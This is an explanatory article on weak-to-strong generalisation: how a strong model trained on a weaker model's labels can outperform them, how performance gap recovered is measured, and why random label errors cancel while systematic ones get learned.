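# Training a strong model on a weak model's labels: why generalisation can filter label errors

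## Weak teachers, strong students and how the gain is measured

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a model trained on a less capable model's labels becomes more accurate than the model that produced them. The less capable model is called the weak teacher, and the learner is called the strong student. Some of the teacher's labels are wrong and nothing marks which ones, yet on new inputs the student answers correctly in many cases where the teacher would have erred. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI coined the name in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to study at small scale a problem they expected later, when people will have to train AI systems on tasks that the systems handle better than their trainers do. With a small model in place of the human supervisor, researchers can run the experiment now and check the student's answers against the true ones.

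A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "favourable" for a film review or "7" for a picture of a handwritten seven. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs come close to the labels. Generalisation is how the model behaves on inputs outside the training set. Correct labels usually come from people and cost money, so researchers began to use pseudo-labels, which a model or a rule produces in place of a trusted source.

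### Pseudo-labels before the weak teacher

Pseudo-labelling grew up in semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have true labels and a great many have none. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) traces its first use with deep networks in that field to Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*. Lee's network is its own teacher. At every update it takes, for each unlabelled image, the class to which it currently gives the highest probability, and training treats that class as the true answer. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

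loss = (average error on true labels) + α × (average error on pseudo-labels).

The weight α stays at zero at first and then rises slowly, because the guesses of a barely trained network would do more harm than good. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the test error from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labelled images, and from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600. Lee's explanation was that images of one class tend to cluster, and that training a network towards confident answers on unlabelled images pushes the boundary between classes into the sparse regions between clusters.

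Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used separate networks for the teacher and student. They trained a teacher on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, and had it label images from a pool of 300 million. A larger student learned from both the true labels and the pseudo-labels, then became the teacher for the next round. The first teacher was 85.0% accurate, and after three rounds the student reached 88.4%. The larger network accounts for only half a point of that gain, since it scored 85.5% when trained on the true labels alone.

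Xie and colleagues also asked why a student can beat its teacher, since the student can learn nothing more from the pseudo-labels once the two give identical outputs. They suspected that the noise added to the student's training was the reason. The teacher labelled clean images, while the student had to reach the same answers from distorted ones, with parts of its network switched off at random. In a test with teacher and student of equal size, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1% with the noise and to 84.3% without it, so the noise explained most of the gain.

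These students always had true labels in their training mix, and their teacher was already about as good as models of its kind got. Burns and colleagues removed both advantages. Their student sees no true labels while training on the task, and it can be far more capable than its teacher.

### Three training runs

The design relies on language models learning in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. In fine-tuning, which is far shorter, it adapts to one task from labelled examples. The teacher's labels are used only in fine-tuning, when the student already has a good deal of knowledge. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of intermediate versions of two open model families and found that students surpass their teachers only once pre-training has progressed far enough.

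For each task Burns and colleagues carry out three runs:

1. They fine-tune a small pre-trained model on true labels from one half of the dataset. This is the weak teacher, and it then labels the other half.
2. They fine-tune a large pre-trained model on that other half, using the teacher's labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when the labels are right.

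The split matters because a teacher's labels would be more accurate than usual on the examples it was trained on. On the language tasks, examples that share a question or a passage always go into the same half. The labels on these tasks are soft, meaning that they give the teacher's probabilities (say, 0.8 for "yes") and not just its answer. In plain fine-tuning, which the paper calls naive, the student only trains to match the labels. To decide when to stop training on the language tasks, the researchers checked the student against further labels from the teacher, so that true answers would not influence the decision.

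### Performance gap recovered, and agreement

The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) ÷ (strong ceiling − teacher accuracy).

A PGR of 0 means the student is exactly as accurate as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if all its labels had been correct. PGR is negative when the student is less accurate than the teacher. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer.

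Suppose a teacher answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Its student corrects 45% of the teacher's errors but gets 5% of the questions the teacher answered correctly wrong.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Teacher wrong | 135 | 165 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The student is 80% accurate. It agrees with the teacher on 665 + 165 = 830 questions, or 83%. If the strong ceiling is 90%, the PGR is (80 − 70) ÷ (90 − 70) = 0.5. The student has then closed half the gap but still repeats 165 (55%) of the teacher's 300 errors.

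In the table, correct answers outnumber errors by seven to three, so a student must correct errors at more than 7/3 the rate at which it spoils correct answers to be more accurate than its teacher. The gain in accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of spoiled answers, and the number of disagreements is the sum of the two, so a student that agrees with its teacher on 83% of questions can be at most 17 points better.

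A flawless student would agree with this teacher on exactly 70% of the questions, the ones the teacher gets right. If agreement is higher than the teacher's accuracy, the student must have copied some of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found that with plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high in every kind of task and at every model size, and often well above the teacher's accuracy.

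PGR depends on the ceiling as much as on the student, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. In a side experiment on ImageNet, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, to teach simple classifiers built on top of two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of only 0.42.

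### What plain fine-tuning achieved

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The student outperformed the teacher in nearly every combination of teacher, student and task, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to two-way choices. The median PGR across tasks was above 0.2 even when the teacher was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. It rose with the size of both teacher and student, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. Individual benchmarks varied a good deal.

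In the chess task, models had to find the best move in a puzzle position. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and exceeded 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. With the teacher held fixed, PGR fell as the student grew. Some students with much weaker teachers were less accurate than a model of the same size that had not been fine-tuned on puzzles.

The third task was reward modelling, a step in training chat assistants where a model learns to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. PGR was usually around 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2, even when the gap between the models was small. This task is the closest of the three to the use Burns and colleagues had in mind, and they concluded that ordinary training on human judgements would probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people.

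Later work on open models has found the same unevenness. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on labels from the much older and smaller GPT-2:

| Task | Teacher | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 |
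| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 |

The three teachers' scores are within three points of one another and the ceilings are within four, so neither can explain a tenfold difference in PGR. The difference must come from something about the tasks or the kind of mistakes GPT-2 makes on them.

The effect is robust. The research group EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The training loss included an extra term that rewards confident answers, but the group's comparisons gave only weak evidence that the term helped.

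Newer student models often outperform their teachers before fine-tuning. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used a teacher that averaged 52.6% over five multiple-choice benchmarks and a student that scored 79.4% before any fine-tuning. Training on the teacher's labels raised the student's score to 86.0%, just short of the 87.0% it reached with true labels. Because PGR measures gains from the teacher's score, most of the gain it counts here was present before training.

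The 2023 figures were not an upper limit. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including plain training on weak labels, and got a best PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A team of AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 on the same dataset.

### The puzzle of imitation

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) puts the oddity in round numbers: how can a student that is 60% accurate learn from a teacher that is 70% accurate and come out at 75%? The training objective makes this stranger still. Suppose that for some input the teacher gives "yes" a probability of q and the student gives it p. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

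loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and it is smallest when p = q. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula. A student with unlimited data and unlimited capacity would therefore do best by reproducing the teacher's output on every input, mistakes included. Agreement would be 100% and PGR zero, as Burns and colleagues point out for the case of infinite training data. This outcome is imitation: the student has learned to predict what the teacher would say. EleutherAI draws the uncomfortable corollary that weak-to-strong generalisation depends on the student not being too good at lowering its loss.

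Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the teacher's errors than smaller students did. Larger students have more capacity to copy, so this is evidence against the explanation that the students were just too small to copy their teachers. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) still described the mechanisms as poorly understood. The explanations researchers have offered since all build on three older ideas.

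Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A teacher might judge film reviews by counting unpleasant words, and so mark "not bad at all" as unfavourable. On most reviews the word count agrees with the writer's real opinion, so both rules fit a few hundred of the teacher's labels almost equally well. Which rule the student learns then depends on its inductive bias. A model trained on millions of reviews may well represent the writer's opinion more readily than a word count.

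Regularisation is any training choice that limits how closely a model fits its labels. One common form adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, so that the model learns a complicated pattern only if the pattern improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Another is early stopping, which ends training before the model has fully fitted its labels.

Regularisation normally guards against overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its particular training examples and does worse on new ones. A student with a weak teacher can also overfit in a second sense, by learning the teacher's mistakes as a general pattern and repeating them on inputs it has never seen. This can happen before the student has seen any example twice. Testing the student on fresh labels from the same teacher would not detect the problem, since the student would match those too.

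EleutherAI connects these ideas in Bayesian terms. The labels are stronger evidence for the teacher's rule than for the true one, but the student starts with a higher prior on the true rule. Suppose the prior odds are R to 1 in favour of the true rule, and each label multiplies the odds by an average factor of e^(−δ), where δ measures how much better the teacher's rule predicts the labels than the true rule does. After n labels the odds are R × e^(−δn), so the true rule remains more probable until n reaches (ln R) ÷ δ. With prior odds of a million to one and a δ of 0.01, that takes about 1,400 labels. If the teacher is wrong 30% of the time and its errors are perfectly predictable, δ is about 0.61 and it takes only 23. If the errors are random, δ is zero and the true rule remains more probable however many labels there are.

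Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian updating, so these numbers are only a guide to the proportions. The students in these experiments typically train on thousands of labels. On the Bayesian reading, if a student still corrects many of its teacher's errors after training on that many labels, either it had a very strong prior towards the true task or the errors are hard to predict.

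## Random noise and systematic errors: why label accuracy alone does not decide the outcome

Two sets of labels can contain the same number of errors and still produce very different students, because some errors follow a pattern that a student can learn. The simplest kind of error to analyse is random label noise, which has no pattern because it flips each correct yes-or-no label with the same probability ρ, whatever the input.

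### Why random errors cancel

For an input x, let t be the probability that the true answer is "yes". For a clear-cut question t is 0 or 1, and it lies in between when x leaves the answer open. A "yes" label comes either from a true "yes" that escaped flipping or from a true "no" that did not, so

P(label = yes | x) = (1 − ρ)t + ρ(1 − t) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)t.

If ρ is below one half, this probability rises with t and passes one half exactly when t does. The more likely noisy label on every input is therefore also the more likely true label, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the true ones.

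If ρ = 0.3 and the questions are clear-cut, a student with the lowest possible loss on the labels gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when the true answer is "yes" and 0.3 when it is "no". Only 70% of the labels are right, but the student's preferred answer is always right because random flips follow no pattern that it could learn.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general version in which a true "yes" flips at a rate ρ₊ and a true "no" at a rate ρ₋. The probability of a "yes" label is then ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)t, and it passes one half at

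t = (½ − ρ₋) ÷ (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

When the two error rates are equal, this threshold is one half. If 30% of the true "yes" labels and 10% of the true "no" labels flip, it moves to two thirds, and a classifier trained on the labels will answer "no" to a question where "yes" has a 60% chance of being true. The classifier still answers clear-cut questions correctly, since a true "yes" keeps its label 70% of the time. For uncertain questions, Natarajan and colleagues showed that weighting the two kinds of error differently restores the correct threshold. In this example, training should count a mistake on a "yes" label as 0.6 and a mistake on a "no" label as 0.4.

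### The price in data

The share of noisy labels with which a classifier disagrees is

disagreement = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × (true error rate).

If noise flips each binary label at random with probability ρ = 0.3, a perfect classifier disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a classifier that errs on 10% of inputs disagrees with 34%. The noise narrows the gap between them from ten percentage points to four, but it preserves the ranking of classifiers. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey of the theory by Diochnos (2026), explains that a learner can therefore still pick the classifier that best fits a large noisy sample.

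Flipping 30% of the labels at random has the same effect as replacing 60% of them with coin tosses, half of which are correct by chance. If ρ is the fraction flipped, only the remaining 1 − 2ρ of the labels, here 40%, carry information, and the gap in measured error rate between any two classifiers shrinks by that factor. The uncertainty in a measured error rate falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as much data. That is 2.8 times as much at ρ = 0.2, 6.25 times at 0.3, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. A better algorithm cannot avoid this increase. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that even a quantum learner needs a number of examples that grows with the same factor.

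In experiments by Natarajan and colleagues, random label errors largely cancelled out on one dataset but did more damage on a small one. On "banana", an artificial dataset of two interlocking curved classes, a standard classifier was 90.8% accurate with clean labels, 90.6% with a fifth of the labels flipped and 88.5% with two fifths flipped. On the Heart dataset, which has only 270 examples, one of their noise-corrected methods was 83.0% accurate with a fifth of the labels flipped but 57.0% with two fifths flipped, only slightly better than always guessing the more common class.

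With enough data, neural networks tolerate far more noise than this. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a set of correctly labelled images and diluted it with copies that carried labels drawn at random:

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 10 | 85% |
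| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (right class among the top five guesses) |

In the MNIST run, only 11 of every 101 labels were correct, where chance would give 10.1. With ten classes, the right label only has to be more common than each of the wrong ones, which doesn't require a majority. Rolnick and colleagues also biased the false labels towards particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common false label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

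Their explanation is that each training step averages the corrections from a batch of examples. The corrections from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made training more robust, as expected if the errors cancel. Larger networks were also more robust than small ones, so limited capacity cannot be why the students avoided learning the errors.

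The amount of data needed matched the theory well. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of 23. The square law predicts a factor of 21.5, because the informative share of the labels fell from 1/11 to 1/51.

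In all of these runs, the false label could depend on the true class but not on the individual image, whereas a weak teacher's errors depend on the individual input.

### Errors that follow from the input

A trained model is a fixed function: given the same sentence twice, it produces the same probabilities twice. The noise formula can accommodate this if the flip rate varies with the input:

P(label = yes | x) = ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))t.

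Uneven noise does not change which label is most probable for an input as long as ρ(x) stays below one half everywhere. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that under such noise, any algorithm that converges to the best classifier for the noisy labels also converges to the best one for the true labels. But for a fixed teacher that gives one answer per input, ρ(x) is 0 where the teacher is right and 1 where it is wrong. Where it is wrong, the factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is −1, so every additional label strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer.

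Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 film-review sentences contain a negation, such as "not bad at all", and a teacher misjudges all of these and no others. Compare its labels with true labels of which 30% have been flipped at random:

| | Random flips | Wrong on every negation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 70% | 70% |
| Labels on the 7,000 sentences without negation | 4,900 right, 2,100 wrong | 7,000 right |
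| Labels on the 3,000 sentences with negation | 2,100 right, 900 wrong | 3,000 wrong |
| Accuracy of the best fit to unlimited labels | 100% | 70% |

With ten times as many sentences, the random flips leave 21,000 right labels and 9,000 wrong ones on the negations, which makes the true pattern easier to find. The teacher mislabels all 30,000 of those negations, so a student trained on its labels can judge negations correctly only by contradicting every label it was given for them.

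Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when noise can depend on the input in any way, every learner's worst-case error stays proportional to the average noise rate, however large the sample. Without clean labels or strong assumptions about the data, simply fitting the noisy labels is about as good as any other method. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly finds that, in its model of weak-to-strong training, fine-tuning on the weak labels does not converge to the true function. A student that outperforms such a teacher must therefore draw on something other than the labels, which in weak-to-strong experiments is its inductive bias, mostly acquired in pre-training.

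A student may be unable to learn a teacher's errors even when the input completely determines them. For example, if a teacher mislabelled every sentence whose letter count was divisible by seven, few language models would learn the rule from a few thousand labels. For a student that didn't learn it, the errors would act like random noise and cancel out. The effect of the errors therefore depends on how well a particular student can predict them from the features it uses, and real teachers' errors fall somewhere between the two columns of the table.

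Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared the effects of a real teacher's errors with those of random ones. The teacher was BiomedCLIP, a medical model that matches images with text. It classified patches of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not and got 27.2% of them wrong. The researchers trained image classifiers on 50,000 of its labels together with between 10 and 1,000 expert labels. They also trained the same classifiers on true labels with 27.2% flipped at random. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers trained with BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.84 to 0.85, about the same as BiomedCLIP itself, while those trained on the randomly flipped labels scored 0.94 to 0.96.

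Adding more of BiomedCLIP's labels hardly helped. Alongside ten expert labels, increasing the number of weak labels from 1,000 to 50,000 raised the AUC only from 0.830 to 0.846. Larger students hardly helped either, as the AUC ceiling stayed between 0.841 and 0.865 for networks of 8 to 89 million parameters. These students were much smaller than their teacher, and most had been pretrained only on everyday photographs, so they had little prior knowledge of tissue to counteract errors in the labels. The result illustrates how systematic errors affect students without strong prior knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about students that have it.

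Random flips can also do more harm than systematic errors. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, BiomedCLIP gave only a crude normal-or-abnormal score, which Xu and colleagues used as the label for all 15. Students trained on this score still beat students trained on random flips by about 0.03 to 0.04 AUC. Most of the findings are rare, and if 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition, flipping 28.3% of the labels at random keeps about 14 true positives and adds 277 false ones. By the formula above, such flips preserve the ranking in principle, but the 5,000 weak labels in the comparison were too few to recover it, whereas the abnormality score still gave some indication of which patients were sick.

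### Changing the errors and keeping the accuracy

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student model usually starts with some knowledge of the task. Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters in this setting by holding label accuracy fixed.

They began with a setting where the student could copy its teacher perfectly. They extracted a mid-sized GPT-4-family model's internal representation of each SciQ science question as a long list of numbers, or features. The student was a linear classifier that used all the features. Each teacher was a linear classifier that used only the first k features. It was trained on 10,000 true labels and then labelled 13,000 further questions. The student can compute anything a teacher computes by giving the remaining features a weight of zero.

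The students hardly improved on these teachers. The students' agreement with them was well above the teachers' accuracy, a sign that the students had copied errors. Agreement was slightly below 100%, probably because the data were finite and the training included a mild penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced each teacher's labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match that teacher's accuracy. The same students, with the same features and number of examples, now became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of the teacher with 300 features. The students recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, which means they removed the random part of the error and kept the systematic part.

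A linear classifier on fixed features is a simple learner, so the next experiment returned to fine-tuned language models. For each dataset the researchers built several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak teacher. They used the teacher's own labels as one set and made the others by flipping true labels on

- randomly chosen examples,
- the longest examples,
- the shortest examples,
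- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was most confidently correct.

PGR varied enormously between these error patterns, although every set of labels was equally accurate. Students trained on the real teacher's labels often improved at first and then began to learn the teacher's errors. They learned the errors much faster when these fell on the longest examples, a pattern that is very easy to learn. With randomly flipped labels, students often kept improving throughout training.

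In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the weak teacher's labels trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to every prompt that stated the teacher's answer and asked for the student's own. The accuracy of the labels and the student's knowledge of the subject were unchanged, but the student could now match the labels just by repeating a word from the prompt, both in training and on the test questions.

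| | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the teacher's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With a loss term that rewards confident answers | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Plain fine-tuning lost almost all of its gain. The confidence term recovered some of it on several tasks, but the spread around its average is more than twice the average.

This is the clearest evidence that students outperform their teachers partly because the teachers are hard to copy. Burns and colleagues suspect that future models will be very good at predicting what a human would say, having read so much human writing, while today's large models seem to have trouble predicting the mistakes of small ones. If so, a future student with human supervisors could be closer to the bottom of the PGR range than present results suggest. The prompt experiment is an upper limit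 on this effect, because no real student is given its supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues give the opposite warning about random flips, that it is easy to choose errors that students filter well but human errors do not look like that.

Theory supports the conclusion that label accuracy alone does not determine the student's error. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, and measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. They construct two cases in which the teachers have the same error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component of the teachers' error. The student's error is 3 when it cannot represent that component, because it then cannot learn it from the labels.

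### Teachers that learned a shortcut

Flipping the labels of the longest examples is artificial, but real models learn similar shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the answer that holds in most of the training data, even though the feature isn't what makes the answer true. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can get most of them right from the background. It will then tend to fail on the minority group, such as cows on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student inherits these errors.

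The answer depends on how common the minority group is in two datasets. Its share is m_T in the labelled data used to train the teacher, m_S in the data that the teacher labels for the student, and m_test in the test set. In the model, teacher and student are both linear regressions on pre-trained features. Both could represent the true answer exactly, but the teacher makes errors because it was trained on limited, noisy data. Its predictions also depend on the background through several features, while the student separates animal and background more cleanly.

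The formulas are simplest when the student's background features have nothing in common with the teacher's and the student has plenty of data:

teacher error = c × [k + D(m_test − m_T)²]

student error = c × [1 + D(m_S − m_T)²]

Here c depends on the noise and size of the teacher's training set, k is one more than the number of background features the teacher uses, and D measures how far apart the majority and minority groups are in those features.

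The student's error contains a 1 where the teacher's has k, because the student drops the noise that the teacher picked up through its extra features. The squared term arises because a fitted line is most reliable near the average of the data it was fitted to. A student without the teacher's background features learns the teacher's predictions averaged over the student's own data. That average falls where the teacher is most reliable if both datasets have the same mix of groups. Otherwise, the student learns from a region where the teacher is less reliable, and more examples from that region do not help.

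With k = 2, D = 20 and a test set split evenly between the groups, the errors in units of c are:

| Minority share in the teacher's data | Minority share in the student's data | Teacher error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |

When the two shares match, the student always gains, and it gains most from the more biased teacher. In the second row, where the shares are 40% and 10%, the student ends up worse than its teacher even with unlimited labels. With these shares, that happens whenever D exceeds 12.5 × (k − 1). The last row is surprising because balancing the student's data is the usual advice against spurious correlations, yet doing so loses most of the possible gain if the teacher learned from unbalanced data. Liu and colleagues also found that the gain shrinks as the two models'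 background features become more alike, since the student can then represent more of the teacher's error.

They tested these predictions on four image datasets, with teachers and students drawn from five pre-trained vision models. In one dataset, Waterbirds, water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land, and only 5% of the original training images are exceptions. Students whose teacher had learned from balanced data gained more as the minority share in their own data rose. Students whose teacher had learned from the original unbalanced data gained on all four datasets when their own data had the same imbalance, but gained less as their data became more balanced. The match is encouraging because the theory is about regression and these were classification tasks.

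In practice the mismatch may be unavoidable, and nobody may know which examples belong to the minority. For this case Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training that needs no group labels. After ordinary fine-tuning, they select the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on their pseudo-labels with a different loss:

loss = (1 − p^q) ÷ q,

where p is the probability that the student gives to the pseudo-label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which grows without limit when the student firmly rejects a label. With a larger q the loss can never exceed 1/q, so a few wrong labels that the student confidently rejects have less influence.

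The second round improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement over ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ, a set of face images in which age correlates with gender, to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, in which objects correlate with backgrounds. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21%.

The researchers removed example selection and the new loss one at a time. For students with a biased teacher and balanced data, selection added 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points of average accuracy, while the new loss added 1.0 or less. With a balanced teacher and unbalanced data, the two contributed more equally. Selection seems to help the biased-teacher students partly by discarding minority examples, about which students tend to be less confident, and so bringing the mix closer to the one that trained the teacher. Despite discarding these examples, selection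 raised accuracy on the worst-off group by 3.7 to 8.6 points in the same comparison.

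## The order of learning: general patterns first, the teacher's mistakes later

Even a student that eventually fits every training label fits some sooner than others. If the student learns the correct labels first, then for part of training it has learned the task but not yet the teacher's mistakes, and a copy saved at that point can be more accurate than the teacher. Researchers found this ordering in image classifiers trained with randomly flipped labels some years before anyone studied weak-to-strong training.

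### Memorisation comes late

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks can memorise labels that contain no pattern. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks without changing any settings. One network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.8% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels in 1,000 classes, and about 90% with the usual regularisation. Random labels took only a few times longer to fit than true ones. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the error on test images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

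Deep networks have the capacity to learn a teacher's errors. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. During training, they tracked accuracy on the training labels and on held-out images with true labels. Held-out accuracy peaked while the networks' predictions still differed from many of the training labels, then fell as the networks fit the rest.

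Two further measurements supported the idea that the networks learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions. Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks from different starting points for one epoch, a single pass through the training data. With true labels, the networks consistently got some images right and others wrong, as expected if they had all found the same few patterns. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. The researchers also measured the share of held-out images that a network classified differently after a barely perceptible change to each pixel. That share rose sharply as the network moved from learning the real patterns to memorising the noise, because it had to bend its class boundaries around individual images.

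Regularisation affected the speed of memorisation more than its eventual outcome. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, was the most effective kind. It slowed the fitting of random labels considerably, with little loss of accuracy on real data. A regulariser that does not prevent memorisation can therefore still be useful if training stops before memorisation has gone far.

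### Why the correct labels dominate at first

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, explained this order by how much each example changes the model's weights. With the cross-entropy loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to the gap between the probability the model gives to a class and the label's value for that class (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the others). An example that the model already fits therefore has almost no effect.

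Take 1,000 examples from two classes whose inputs scatter around two opposite centres, and suppose that 300 of the labels are wrong at random. Training then goes through three stages:

1. At the start the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every example pulls with a force of 0.5. The 700 correct labels pull towards the line that separates the classes and the 300 wrong ones pull away from it, which leaves a net pull of 400 × 0.5 = 200 in the right direction. Each example also pulls in a direction peculiar to itself, but these individual pulls point all over the place and largely cancel.
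2. As the model improves, the correctly labelled examples lose their force. If the model gives the true class a probability of p on every example, the correct labels pull with a total of 700 × (1 − p) and the wrong ones with 300 × p. The two totals are equal at p = 0.7.
3. From then on, the shared direction cannot reduce the loss any further. The model can only fit the wrong labels by using whatever distinguishes each mislabelled example from the rest. If the inputs have enough dimensions, it can do this for every one of them.

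When 30% of the labels are wrong because of random flips, the balance point of 0.7 is also the best prediction, so by the end of the second stage the model has learned all the general patterns in the labels. Memorisation strengthens quickly beyond that point. At p = 0.95, the total pull is 35 from the correct labels and 285 from the wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with fewer input dimensions than examples but more input dimensions than correct labels. Early in training, the classifier gets better at predicting the true class, even for mislabelled examples, but with unlimited training it memorises every wrong label. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, a deep network also first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images and later switched to the wrong labels.

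The remedy in the paper adds a term to the loss that ties the model to its own earlier outputs:

loss = cross-entropy + β × average of log(1 − overlap of p and t).

Here p is the model's current probabilities for an example, t is a record of its past ones, and the overlap is the sum over classes of p times t. The logarithm falls as the overlap grows, so training rewards agreement with the earlier outputs. On correctly labelled examples, the term still supplies a gradient after the cross-entropy gradient has faded. On mislabelled ones, it offsets the gradient towards the wrong label. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the term prevented memorisation, and the network went on to reach high accuracy on both groups of images.

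All this depends on the wrong labels having no consistent pattern. If a teacher misjudges every review that contains a negation, its errors follow a pattern, and a student can learn it early. The record t would then contain the mistake, and the extra term would reinforce it. The outcome depends on how quickly the student learns the pattern in the errors compared with the pattern in the task.

### How fast each component is learned

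We can calculate these speeds exactly for simple students, such as a model that adds up fixed features, each multiplied by a trainable weight, and trains on the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. The model's output splits into independent components, each with a strength λ that measures how far the output moves when the weights change. Features that vary a lot across the data, such as the general tone of a review, contribute to strong components, while features that matter in only a few reviews contribute to weak ones.

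Along one component, write the student's output as a = √λ × w, where w is a weight that starts at zero, and write b for the teacher's output. The loss is ½(b − a)². Gradient flow is an idealised form of training that takes infinitely small steps downhill. It changes w at the rate √λ × (b − a), so a itself changes at the rate λ(b − a). The solution is

a(t) = b × (1 − e^(−λt)).

After training for time t, the student has therefore copied a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the teacher's output in that component. At t = 5, the fraction is 99% for a component with λ = 1 and 5% for one with λ = 0.01. The weaker component takes until t = 500 to reach 99%.

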